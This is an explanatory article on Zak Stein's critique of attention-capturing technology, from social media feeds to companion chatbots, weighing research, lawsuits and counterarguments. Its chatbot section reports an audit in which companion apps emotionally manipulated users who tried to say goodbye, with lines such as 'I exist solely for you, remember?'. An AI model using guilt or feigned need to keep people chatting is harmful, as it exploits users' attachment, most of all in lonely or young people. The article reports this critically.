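# Zak Stein's critique of attention-capturing technology and its effects on human development

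## Who Zak Stein is and how Stein thinks people develop

Zak Stein is an American philosopher of education and a critic of attention capture, which means designing a product to take and hold as much of a person's attention as possible, usually to sell advertising. He thinks such products damage the relationships through which children become competent and responsible adults, and through which one generation hands on what it knows to the next. This goes further than the common complaint that they waste time or make their users unhappy. Stein first made this case about smartphones and social media, but he now makes it mainly about chatbots. He thinks they lead people to bond with a machine as they would with a parent or a friend, which he calls "attachment hacking."

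Both versions of the critique rest on a theory of how people grow up. Stein had published parts of the theory by 2019, before today's kind of chatbot existed.

### Career and main works

Stein studied philosophy and religion at Hampshire College, then educational neuroscience, human development and the philosophy of education at Harvard, according to his biography posted by The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast on which he is a regular guest. At Harvard he co-founded what became Lectica, a non-profit that works to reform large-scale standardized testing. His first book, *Social Justice and Educational Measurement* (2016), grew out of his dissertation and covers the history and ethical consequences of standardized tests. His second, *Education in a Time Between Worlds* (2019), discusses the relation between schooling and technology more broadly.

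The early work on testing influenced Stein's later thinking. In *Education is the Metacrisis*, Stein (2019) warns that societies in trouble tend to set up metrics before they know what they ought to measure, because the numbers feel like progress. By this reasoning, a rise in test scores does not prove that a classroom technology is good for children.

Stein also co-founded the Civilization Research Institute, the Center for World Philosophy and Religion and the Consilience Project, according to the podcast page for The Great Simplification's *Values, Education, AI and the Metacrisis*. The Consilience Project is the most relevant of these to the critique of technology. It published a team-written essay against "nihilistic design", meaning design that ignores how a technology changes what people value. Stein has discussed the essay publicly.

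On February 20, 2026, Fairplay (2026), an American non-profit that opposes marketing to children, announced the launch of the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition and named Stein as its founder. The other partners were the Human Change Foundation, the Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris co-founded, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where Mitch Prinstein is a professor of psychology. The coalition set out to document psychological risks from AI, inform product design and public policy, and help clinicians recognize and treat the resulting conditions. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog article that draws on the coalition's own literature review, dates the coalition's first conversations to September 2025. By January 21, the Center for Humane Technology was asking listeners of its podcast episode *Attachment Hacking and the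 Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026) to send in their stories.

The coalition has evidently since dropped "Harms" from its name, as the founder and partners are the same in the AI Psychological Research Coalition's press release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). The release followed a meeting at Chapel Hill on October 19 and 20. NPR's Chatterjee (2026) reported in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. The participants agreed on a list of urgent research areas that included attachment and child development. The coalition is not neutral, though. It describes its literature review, which SmarterArticles quotes, as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and Fairplay was already campaigning for chatbot legislation when it joined.

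### Education and schooling

Stein gives the fullest spoken account of his theory in *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, a long conversation on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. He begins by distinguishing education from schooling. Stein equates education with intergenerational transmission, in which older people pass skills, knowledge and values to younger ones. This is as old as the species, and people were teaching each other about digging sticks and the first calendars long before anyone built a classroom. Schooling is a fairly recent arrangement in which a society separates teaching from the rest of life and hands it to one kind of institution.

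In the 2019 essay, Stein holds that education in this sense comes before politics, because a political order needs people who can run it, who accept its authority and who find some meaning in keeping it going. Each generation has to learn all of this from the one before. He credits the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas with working out the point in the 1970s, and adds that a large share of a society's adults must be busy with this teaching at any time. When they fail at it, important posts go unfilled and institutions lose their legitimacy. Stein calls this kind of breakdown a "metacrisis", meaning a crisis in how people understand themselves and the world.

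Because Stein's definition of education extends beyond schooling, a phone can do educational damage at the dinner table as well as by disrupting lessons or lowering marks. A child can get excellent marks while their education goes badly. The broader definition also makes the critique harder to test, since no exam measures whether one generation has passed on to the next what it needed to.

### Joint attention and teacherly authority

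Stein reduces education to a scene with a younger person, an older person and something in the world that concerns them both, such as a tool, an animal track or a story about an ancestor. In his standard example, it is getting cold, and a child who has no idea how to start a fire wants to learn. An adult who knows how wants to teach the child, and they make the fire together.

Two of Stein's main concepts come from this scene. One is joint attention, a standard term in developmental psychology for two people attending to the same thing while each is aware that the other is doing so. A child who glances up from the sparks to check that the adult has seen them too is attending jointly with the adult. Two strangers who happen to look at the same fire from opposite sides of a valley are not, because neither is aware of the other. Stein is interested in joint attention that lasts, for hours on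 one task and for years across a childhood. Humans take longer to mature than other animals, so the scene of child, elder and world repeats for far longer in their lives.

The other concept is teacherly authority, Stein's own term. The adult at the fire has it because the adult is more skilled and the child recognizes this. Both conditions are necessary, so an expert whom nobody recognizes lacks teacherly authority, as does a fraud with an admiring audience.

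Stein also claims that long-lasting joint attention is the trait that sets humans apart from other complex mammals, which he admits is a strong claim. The fire story illustrates this but does not prove it, and he allows that the scene may be more an archetype than prehistory. His criticism of technology requires only the more modest claim that children learn much of what matters through joint attention and would have trouble learning it another way.

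Schools create a second source of authority, because they can give a teacher power over children whether or not that person has anything to teach them. Stein calls the fire-maker's authority organic or spontaneous, and he warns that institutional authority without real skill makes propaganda possible. He would have accepted the authority of some of his own teachers anywhere, because they knew their subject and cared about their pupils, but with others he pretended to learn.

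Children notice the difference, Stein thinks, partly because real teacherly authority has a moral side. Good teachers invest emotion in their pupils and think about them outside class. Stein worries about children who become cynical about authority itself and can no longer recognize a good teacher. Cynicism about titles does a child no harm if the child can still recognize one.

### Attachment and introjection

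Stein uses attachment theory to explain why the child in the fire scene should care what the adult thinks. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby set out the theory in a three-volume work. Attachment is the system by which a child, and later an adult, bonds to particular people for safety and comfort. Stein says it starts as an instinct to stay close to the mother because she supplies food and protection. He stresses how old the instinct is, citing Konrad Lorenz's research on how young water birds fix on a parent.

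Stein thinks attachment helps people survive and also shapes their identity. In *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, the Center for Humane Technology's written digest of his January interview, he argues that the bonds a person forms early become the template for later ones, and that the quality of a person's major attachments is the main predictor of mental health. The claim about mental health is much stronger than the rest of his theory requires, and the article offers no figures for it.

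Parents' attention also matters because it is scarce. Parents are busy, so when they turn to a child, the child learns that he or she matters. Rutt compared this to costly signalling in game theory, where a signal is credible because sending it takes effort or resources, and Stein agreed. Too little attention harms a child, and so does unpredictable attention, which leaves the child anxiously working out whether the mother is available. But Stein thinks unlimited attention is also bad, because a child who never has to wait for it grows up spoiled or narcissistic.

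Stein says that attachment disorders are spreading, but he uses the term far more broadly than a clinician would. He applies it to the anxious pattern and to a teenager's overwhelming devotion to a celebrity. Psychologists generally regard anxious attachment as a common variation, and keep the formal diagnosis for young children who have suffered serious neglect.

Stein takes the idea of introjection from object relations theory, a school of psychoanalysis. Introjection means taking a loved person's standards into one's own mind, where they continue to regulate one's behaviour. Stein describes a boy who gets to know his father, begins to imagine what being his father is like, and tries to become like him. Later, the boy stops himself from doing something because he can hear what his father would say. This goes beyond mimicry, such as copying the father's walk or jokes, because the father's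 judgement guides the boy when the father is absent.

Rutt objected that parents vary enormously and that many are bad at parenting, and Stein readily agrees that there is a crisis of parenting. On his account, a child with cruel or absent parents still internalizes somebody, perhaps the frightening parent or whatever seemed most powerful and predatory in the child's surroundings. The theory therefore implies that how children turn out depends greatly on whom, or what, they are attached to, and that human company alone doesn't guarantee good people.

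### How a child acquires a conscience

Stein's account of moral development connects these ideas to how people use language. Suppose, he told Rutt, that he promises to bring Rutt a glass of water next week. The promise conveys some information, but it also creates an obligation that lasts until he keeps or breaks it. Philosophers call the study of such acts speech act theory, and the wider study of what people do with words pragmatics. Stein considers this central to conversation, because people who talk to each other are constantly settling what each owes the other.

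Stein offered an example from the interview. He had just committed himself to the view that society should limit children's use of conversational AI. If he then used the same programme to sell a product containing such a system, people would say that he could not be trusted, not that he had malfunctioned. A machine's error calls for repair, whereas a broken commitment calls for blame, and only a being whom others can blame can make a commitment.

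Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A child bonds with the people who protect and attend to him or her at some cost to themselves.
2. Over years of talk about things they attend to together, the child and these people make promises, accept duties and protest when someone lets them down.
3. Nobody can take part in such exchanges in earnest unless others can hold that person to account.
4. The child introjects the standards of the people on the other side of the exchanges, and those standards become the child's conscience.

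It follows that a child needs to grow up in conversation with people who can be held to their word. The third premise is about what promising is, and it is plausible whatever one thinks of the rest. The fourth is about psychology, and the argument depends mostly on it. One might object that children also pick up moral standards from novels, films and religious stories, none of which can promise anything. Stein could reply that his original scene already includes stories, but somebody tells them, and the child cares about them partly because that person does. This reply works less well for a child who reads alone. Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish how much of this conversation a child needs, or whether a few hours a day would be enough.

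### Stein's view of technology

Stein does not oppose technology, and he has a personal reason not to. He is dyslexic, and when he was at primary school in the 1980s his mother bought him a calculator-sized digital dictionary at Radio Shack, an electronics shop. He typed in his best guess at a word, and the device gave him the correct spelling and a definition. That let him write words he had heard but could not spell, and he believes it made him smarter. His second book proposes a network of "educational hubs" that would use digital technology to bring learners and teachers together.

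Stein separates tools that enhance a person from tools that act as a prosthesis by what the person can still do once the tool is taken away. Someone who has trained with weights is still strong after leaving the gym, but lifting the same weights in a powered exoskeleton would not have made them stronger. Stein learned to navigate with map and compass as a Boy Scout. He considers satellite navigation a prosthesis for anyone who never learned another way, though he uses it himself in cities he does not expect to visit again.

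Stein's spell checker enlarged his vocabulary, which he would have kept without the device, but he still relies on spell checking to write, so the test has to be applied skill by skill. Rutt objected that civilization advances because people stop learning the layers beneath their own work, and that hardly anyone who builds a website today needs to know what the processor is doing. Stein accepted this. He asks which abilities people can safely hand over, and he is most reluctant to hand over the ones that children acquire through a relationship with an adult. He judges old technologies by the same standard. Socrates complained about writing, but Stein thinks it eventually brought people closer together.

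## Social media and the design of products for engagement

Stein's argument about social media comes from *Technology Is Not Values Neutral*, an essay that a team at the Consilience Project published in 2022, and from a podcast conversation about the essay, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 067*. It has four premises:

1. Technologies change what people value, as well as what they can do.
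2. A system tuned for engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks and time spent, will favour compulsive use whatever its makers intended.
3. Compulsive use weakens attention and relationships.
4. Makers could foresee much of this, so they are responsible for it.

Most of the research concerns the harm to users, and it supports a weaker claim than the one Stein makes.

### How a bathroom scale changes values

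In economics, an externality is a cost that a product imposes on outsiders, such as factory smoke. The Consilience team extends the idea to include harm to minds, relationships and culture, which it calls psychosocial externalities.

The essay's simplest example is the bathroom scale. It gave people an exact and very personal number, which they came to treat as a measure of their health, although blood pressure and several other measures are better. Industries grew up around lowering that number. The essay mentions a correlation between bathroom scales and anorexia, but Stein told Rutt that this is not a causal claim, since some societies have the scales but less anorexia than the United States. He thinks the scale made it possible for people to judge themselves in a new way, and that many did.

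In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs the philosopher Joseph Pitt's case against the view that technology embodies values. Pitt holds that saying an object contains values is trivial unless someone can find them there, and that a bridge's blueprint contains only lengths and materials. Miller replies that an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to serve a value-laden purpose and those features have no other reasonable justification. Bars across a city bench that stop homeless people from lying down seem to be such features.

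Stein's argument is largely independent of this dispute. It depends only on the causal claim that using a technology changes what people care about, which Pitt could accept while denying that the values are in the object. How large the change is and whether it is bad are then empirical questions.

### Nihilistic design and Facebook

The Consilience team distinguishes four approaches to design, which it offers as a rough guide and not as sociology. Each would treat the bathroom scale differently:

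- **Naively optimistic design** assumes that technology brings good values with it, so more weighing must be an improvement.
- **Luddite design** assumes that technology brings bad values with it, and would get rid of the scale.
- **Nihilistic design** ignores or plays down the effect on values. The maker builds an accurate scale and leaves the rest to the customer.
- **Axiological design**, which the team recommends, makes psychological and social effects part of the design goals and limits from the start. A designer might show a monthly trend instead of a daily number, for instance, if daily weighing made people obsessive.

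The team believes nihilistic design dominates today. The team rejects the luddite approach because people who refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those who adopt it.

Facebook is the main example. Stein accepted that its founders wanted to connect people, but said that revenue later became more important to them. He called the result nihilistic because, in his view, companies fall back on profit when they haven't thought seriously about any other value. Rutt, drawing on an interview with Steven Levy, who wrote a book about Facebook, said instead that the company cared most about growth and engagement before it went public. It measured growth by how many people had been active in the past 30 days, and engagement by how long they stayed each day. Stein replied that these goals were equally unreflective, and admitted that he meant the word "nihilistic" to provoke.

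Rutt's version helps the argument because it explains how people who sincerely believed in connecting the world could build something harmful, even if no one was greedy.

### How a feed holds attention

A social media feed depends on a recommender system, which is software that ranks posts separately for each user. As Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, such systems largely choose the items that they predict will produce views, clicks and watch time. A simplified version works like this:

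1. When someone opens the app, the software gathers hundreds of posts that it could show.
2. For each post, a statistical model predicts what this person will do, based on what they and similar users did before.
3. The software combines the predictions into one score, using weights that the company has chosen.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.
5. The software records what the person clicks, skips and watches, and the model learns from the new data.

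Suppose a feed scores each post by adding the probability of a like, five times the probability of a comment, and a tenth of the expected viewing time in seconds. A friend's holiday photo with a 30% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and four seconds of expected viewing scores 0.8. A stranger's angry video with a 5% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a comment and 20 seconds of expected viewing scores 2.55, so the feed shows it first. If the person watches it, similar videos will score higher tomorrow.

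This formula does not measure whether the person was glad to have watched. Someone who loves the videos and someone who wishes they could stop will produce much the same data.

Unpredictable rewards also keep people using social media. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals keep pressing a lever most persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses. Most posts in a feed are dull, but the next one might be wonderful, and users have to keep scrolling to find out. Likes are also unpredictable. Notifications bring people back, sometimes for a message worth having, and after enough repetitions people check their phones without being notified. Stein also alleged that Facebook holds back likes until a user is about to leave, but he gave no source for this.

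There is decent evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see. Stray and colleagues cite research, including a field experiment on toxic posts, showing that sensational, moralizing and toxic posts attract more engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalization with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarized. Neither work measures compulsion. The premise is also too strong, because companies choose what the ranking weighs and could include users' later regrets. It is safer to say that a system tuned only for engagement does not penalize compulsive use, and will encourage it wherever it increases viewing.

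Rutt blames advertising. He worked in the early 1980s at The Source, an online service that charged by the minute, and he recalls that it tried to give customers the most value in the least time. Stein doubts that banning advertising would be enough. He says that TikTok without advertisements would still choose videos to suit each viewer, and that a company that relies on subscriptions also wants its customers to feel that they need it.

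### Stein and Tristan Harris

Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a former design ethicist at Google, had already made much of this argument. Nusca (2018), in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*, reports a talk in which Harris described attention as the business model of Google, Facebook, Netflix and others. Harris thought that calling the problem "addiction" obscured what was new, which he called "AI pointed at our brains." Stein credits him with the idea that technology "downgrades" people, making them less capable as their tools become more capable. The Center's Ledger of Harms, an online catalogue of research on social media's damage, is close to the record of psychosocial externalities that Stein wants.

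Stein also thinks that small children need joint attention, and that they miss some of it when, for example, their father is looking at his phone. An adult who wastes an evening on Instagram can have a better one tomorrow, but a child has less time to make up the loss because childhood is short.

The theory also makes it harder to let users decide what is good for them. The name of Harris's earlier organization, Time Well Spent, suggests that people can judge how well they spend their time. If technology changes what people value, they may come to approve of a life they would once have found impoverished. This is a problem for satisfaction surveys, but it also lets Stein dismiss happy users, so he needs evidence of harm that doesn't depend on their approval.

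### Experiments on quitting and changing the feed

The largest experiments on quitting social media found small benefits. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest to leave for one. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

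According to data from participants' phones, people who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of theirs on other apps. The experiment therefore mainly compares these two platforms with other apps, whereas Stein wants to compare them with family dinner.

Smaller trials give larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants, with an average age of 24. Cutting down or quitting reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations after a correction for publication bias. This is a worthwhile benefit, but participants in such trials know that they have cut down and may expect to feel better. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having both groups quit for at least a week.

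*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported a cohort study of 373 young adults in which symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% and anxiety by 16.1% after a one-week break from social media. The study was not a randomized trial, so some of the improvement may be due to participants' expectations or to symptoms easing on their own, as they often do after a bad week. Participants' screen time rose slightly.

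The best evidence on attention comes from a trial that blocked all internet access on phones, not just social media. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues tested an app that did this for two weeks but allowed calls and texts. The trial had 467 participants, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025). Castelo and colleagues compare the gain in sustained attention to reversing ten years of age-related decline. Depressive symptoms fell by 0.56, but this figure is the average change divided by the variation in individual changes, so it isn't comparable with the 0.25 above.

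McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that only 57% of participants installed the app and that a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. This low compliance may reflect how hard people find it to stay offline.

Rutt cited a more dramatic finding, that a phone lying in view reduces attention even when it is off. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* reports that some later experiments confirmed the effect, while others found no effect or gave inconsistent results.

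Changing the feed has had smaller effects than quitting social media. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 adults over six months around the 2024 election, testing five alternative rankings against a control group. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and well-being did not change. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so better content does not necessarily drive users away. However, the researchers designed the rankings to reduce political division, not to make the feed easier to put down.

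The evidence on relationships is weaker. *Digital bridges to social connection*, a meta-analysis, pooled five studies of young people who reduced their social media use. Loneliness fell by 0.24 standard deviations, but the margin of error just included zero. Two studies of social connectedness showed no effect. *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* describes an earlier trial in which people who left Facebook saw more of their family and friends, but that trial relied on self-reports. Castelo and colleagues' participants also spent more time with others in person, according to *Blocking internet on mobile devices for two weeks improves subjective well-being*, a news summary. People seem to spend more time together when the whole phone becomes less interesting, but mostly open another app when they lose only one platform.

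### The dispute over adolescents

These trials mostly studied adults, while Stein worries most about children. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case for concern about children in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that smartphones replaced a childhood of play in the early 2010s, and that lost sleep, lost time with friends, broken attention and addiction explain much of the later rise in adolescent depression and anxiety. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a *Nature* review that researchers had searched for large effects and found small and mixed ones. She thinks some teenagers may use social media more because they are already troubled.

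Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The reviews that May and colleagues summarize give correlations with depression of 0.11 to 0.17, or about 1% to 3% of the variation. For "problematic" users, who show signs of addiction, the correlation is 0.32, or about 10% of the variation. That figure is the most relevant to Stein because his premise is about compulsive use. But the symptoms of addiction include distress, so some overlap with depression is expected.

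Long-term studies can help to show whether heavier social media use comes before lower well-being or after it. Orben and colleagues (2022) followed 17,409 young people in Britain and found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at around ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten. When children's use rose above their own average, they tended to have more depressive symptoms the next year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict heavier use later. The effects were small, and something else in the children's lives could have caused both changes.

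Haidt reasonably replies to the experiments that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stayed, so the benefit of everyone quitting could be much larger. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also cite research showing that college students' mental health worsened as Facebook spread from campus to campus in 2004 and 2005. That supports Haidt on group effects, but it complicates an argument about engagement ranking, because Facebook had no news feed at the time.

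### TikTok, tics and brain damage

Stein's harshest claims are about TikTok. He told Rutt that it pollutes minds the way a factory might pollute a water supply, and that the result is almost like brain damage. He also said that overuse strongly correlates with psychiatric disorders in adolescents, including tics.

Around 2020 and 2021, clinics in several countries saw teenagers, mostly girls, with sudden movements and outbursts that resembled Tourette syndrome. Many of them had watched videos of people with tics. Their tics were real, and neurologists generally class them as functional symptoms, meaning that the nervous system works abnormally without structural damage. Müller-Vahl and colleagues (2022) described German patients whose tics resembled those of a popular YouTuber. This suggests that vulnerable young people picked up the symptoms from particular videos, but it does not show that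 hours of scrolling injure the brain. In Castelo and colleagues' trial, attention spans recovered in two weeks, so they were not damaged in the ordinary medical sense. Stein would do better to drop the comparison to brain damage.

### What makers could have foreseen

One of Rutt's two objections to holding designers responsible was that distant effects are nearly impossible to predict, as he had learned from years of involvement with the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. He asked whether a 23-year-old founder could have foreseen that measuring engagement would help to spread QAnon, a conspiracy movement. Stein conceded that nobody could have, just as the inventors of the car could not have foreseen the interstate highways. But some effects are obvious. Anyone who hands out an addictive substance and judges it by how many people come back for more should expect addiction.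 For effects that are harder to predict, Stein wants society to monitor psychosocial externalities after a product's release, as it monitors pollution, and makers to change the product when harm appears.

The other objection is that The Source was losing money and could barely stay in business, so it had nothing to spend on studying third-order effects. Stein agreed that this is a serious obstacle and said that the incentives behind technology would have to change. He believes that products designed for people's good could eventually win customers, as whole foods win over people who notice that they feel better. The comparison is not very encouraging, because processed food still sells extremely well.

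Harm from social media is also harder to monitor than pollution. Allcott and colleagues needed 35,000 participants and Meta's cooperation to detect effects of around 0.05 standard deviations. A company with billions of users could run such a study but a start-up could not, so it seems reasonable to expect more of a company as it grows, and most of all once its own staff have found signs of harm.

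On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided against Meta and YouTube, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The plaintiff, a woman aged 20, said that her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would do the same.

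This verdict supports Stein on responsibility, but it concerns one person and doesn't settle the scientific question. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the premise behind such verdicts. It also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers presented editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and so got around Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post.

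A larger case ended without a verdict in August, when Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The states said that Meta knew its products contributed to addiction, according to *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026). During the trial, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's designers focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of users' well-being. Under the proposed settlement, Meta will pay roughly one month's worth of its 2025 revenue, cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during school hours and limit the display of likes.

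## Chatbots and the move from attention to attachment

A social media feed holds people's attention, but a chatbot can also appear to care about them. It can ask a user about her day, bring it up again the next day and tell her it missed her. Stein thinks such attachment hacking makes chatbots more dangerous than social media feeds. The Center for Humane Technology calls the business of profiting from people's bonds with machines the "attachment economy".

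### A bad relationship instead of an addiction

Stein likens attention capture to substance abuse and attachment hacking to a bad relationship. Someone who can't stop scrolling has a habit and may recover by staying off the app until the craving fades. But taking the phone away from someone who has bonded with a chatbot doesn't remove their belief that another being knows and needs them.

Stein therefore advises families to stay in contact without giving ultimatums, even when the person frightens or frustrates them, and to slowly point out how the chatbot manipulates its user. He also tells them to expect grief, because the person is losing a relationship that felt real. This resembles the usual advice for helping someone in an abusive relationship, but Stein admits that there is no established treatment for attachment to a chatbot.

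In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes an audit of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. The audit found emotional manipulation on five major platforms when users tried to say goodbye. One chatbot wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?", and another described its character grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment, such replies kept people chatting longer. De Freitas thinks they work because people have instincts both to seek comfort and to care for others in distress. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

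A feed cannot make anyone feel guilty in this way. But the companies use the guilt to raise engagement, so attachment hacking is often a new means of capturing attention.

### Why Stein says a chatbot cannot attend or promise

Stein's argument has four steps:

1. People develop through bonds with others who can owe them something.
2. A chatbot only simulates attention and commitment, so it cannot owe anyone anything.
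3. Many people will come to prefer chatbots, which are always available and never hold them to account.
4. Their bonds with other people will then weaken.

The opening premise comes from Stein's account of how a child acquires a conscience. He defended the claim about simulation on The Jim Rutt Show. Rutt objected that a chatbot does attend to users, since it responds to what they say. Stein answered that calculators and cars respond too. He defines attention as limited and belonging to an agent with a body, whereas a chatbot is always available. Rutt did not accept that machines could never attend, and the two left the question open.

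Scarcity explains why a parent's attention means so much to a child, but it seems a poor definition of attention, since a parent with endless free time could still attend to a child. Stein also didn't explain why attention needs a body. His argument doesn't need either claim, because a child takes a warm response as a sign that somebody cares, and that sign is misleading if nobody does.

The case about promises is stronger. A chatbot can write "I promise to remind you", and software may deliver the reminder more reliably than a friend would. But by Stein's test the message is not a promise, because nobody can blame the software if it fails. Stein asks who is responsible when a machine lies to a child, and says that without an answer there is no moral relationship.

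The law sometimes holds a company responsible for what its chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a company owes a child only what a seller owes a customer, and it can alter or withdraw a companion chatbot whenever it likes. Stein compares this to having a girlfriend whom a corporation could change or take away.

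Rutt explained the final step by treating attention as a budget. If someone has a million units of attention a year for other people and gives 900,000 of them to an AI, only 100,000 remain for humans. Rutt suggested that this would damage the person's character, and Stein agreed. The calculation only works if time with chatbots replaces time with people. It might instead replace television or Instagram, just as people who left Facebook mostly moved to other apps.

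### Teddy bears and artificial parents

Stein distinguishes companion chatbots from teddy bears, which children can love without harm. Psychoanalysts call the bear a transitional object because it comforts a child while the mother is away and helps the child learn to calm down alone. Stein says that a bear never talks or claims to have feelings, that a healthy child would choose the mother over the bear, and that children outgrow their bears. A companion chatbot claims to care, and he thinks it soothes its users, so they never learn to soothe themselves. In his view, adults who rely on one have gone back to needing a transitional object.

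Talking back cannot be the whole problem, because imaginary friends talk too, and psychologists who study them generally find nothing wrong with the children who have them. But a child makes up what an imaginary friend says, while a company shapes what a chatbot says. Nobody yet knows whether children outgrow chatbots, because today's kind has existed for only a few years. A therapist who commented on the Center's article said that a child with a teddy bear still has adults around, whereas AI companions often take the place of those adults. If that is right, a chatbot might do little harm to a child in a loving home but much more to a child in a lonely one.

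Rutt suggested that some children might be better off with a well-designed artificial parent than with the one they have. Stein called this an unfortunate question to have to answer. He blamed social media for much of the crisis in parenting, and said he was tired of buying solutions from the people who had caused the problem. Rutt asked how he knew that AI tools were making children's lives worse. Stein cited statistics on social media, and Rutt replied that nobody yet knew how chatbots affected children.

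Distrust of the companies is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't answer Rutt. Stein conceded that a robot nanny might do better than a human one at first, because the child might get fewer burns from the stove and learn three languages. But he worries about how a person who grew up mostly with machines would relate to other people at 18.

Experiments by the psychologist Harry Harlow in the 1950s and 1960s give this worry some support. He raised infant rhesus monkeys with dummy mothers. The infants clung to a soft cloth dummy even when only a wire one gave milk. They survived, but many grew up unable to mate normally or care for their young. Infants who also played with other young monkeys every day did much better. Chatbots are far more responsive than cloth dummies, so these results may not apply to them. Still, the experiments show that a substitute can comfort an infant without preparing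 it for adult life, and that other company can prevent much of the harm.

Foster care is a third option, besides a neglectful parent and an artificial one. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned young children from Romanian orphanages to foster families or to the usual institutional care. The fostered children were much more likely to form secure attachments. Rutt could fairly reply that good foster parents are in short supply, a limit that doesn't apply to software.

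### Bonds with chatbots and "subclinical attachment disorder"

De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four usual signs of attachment: they seek closeness, suffer when separated, turn to the companion in distress and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives. The evidence for the last sign is the weakest. In one study, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked their chatbot below all their human relationships. Stein's claim therefore fits companion apps better than general assistants, at least for typical users.

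It is less clear whether people prefer these bonds to human ones. De Freitas cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, a third of whom had at some point chosen an AI over a person for a serious conversation. About 31% found talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends. In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). But confiding in a chatbot about something embarrassing does not amount to preferring it to people, since teenagers have long used diaries for things they would not tell their mothers.

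Stein uses the term "subclinical attachment disorder" for people who would rather have intimate relationships with machines than with friends, partners or parents. He considers this a bigger problem than the extreme cases in the news. Clinicians do not recognize such a condition. "Subclinical" normally describes a mild form of an agreed disorder, such as low mood that falls short of depression. Neither of the two formal diagnoses for neglected children involves preferring machines. Stein may have noticed something real, but nobody can say that it affects millions until someone defines the symptoms and counts the people who have them.

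Attachment clearly matters to mental health, but his claim that it is the main predictor also goes beyond the evidence. In a meta-analysis by Fearon and colleagues (2010), insecurely attached children scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on aggression and similar problems. Groh and colleagues (2012) found a difference of only 0.15 for anxiety, depression and withdrawal, which explains less than 1% of the variation among children. The link is stronger in adults. A 2022 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* found a correlation of 0.42 between anxious attachment and poor mental health, or about 18% of the variation. However, adults usually report both in the same questionnaire, and depression can make people feel unloved, so the correlation may overstate the effect of attachment. Twin studies attribute nearly 40% of the variation in major depression to genes.

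### What trials and surveys find about loneliness

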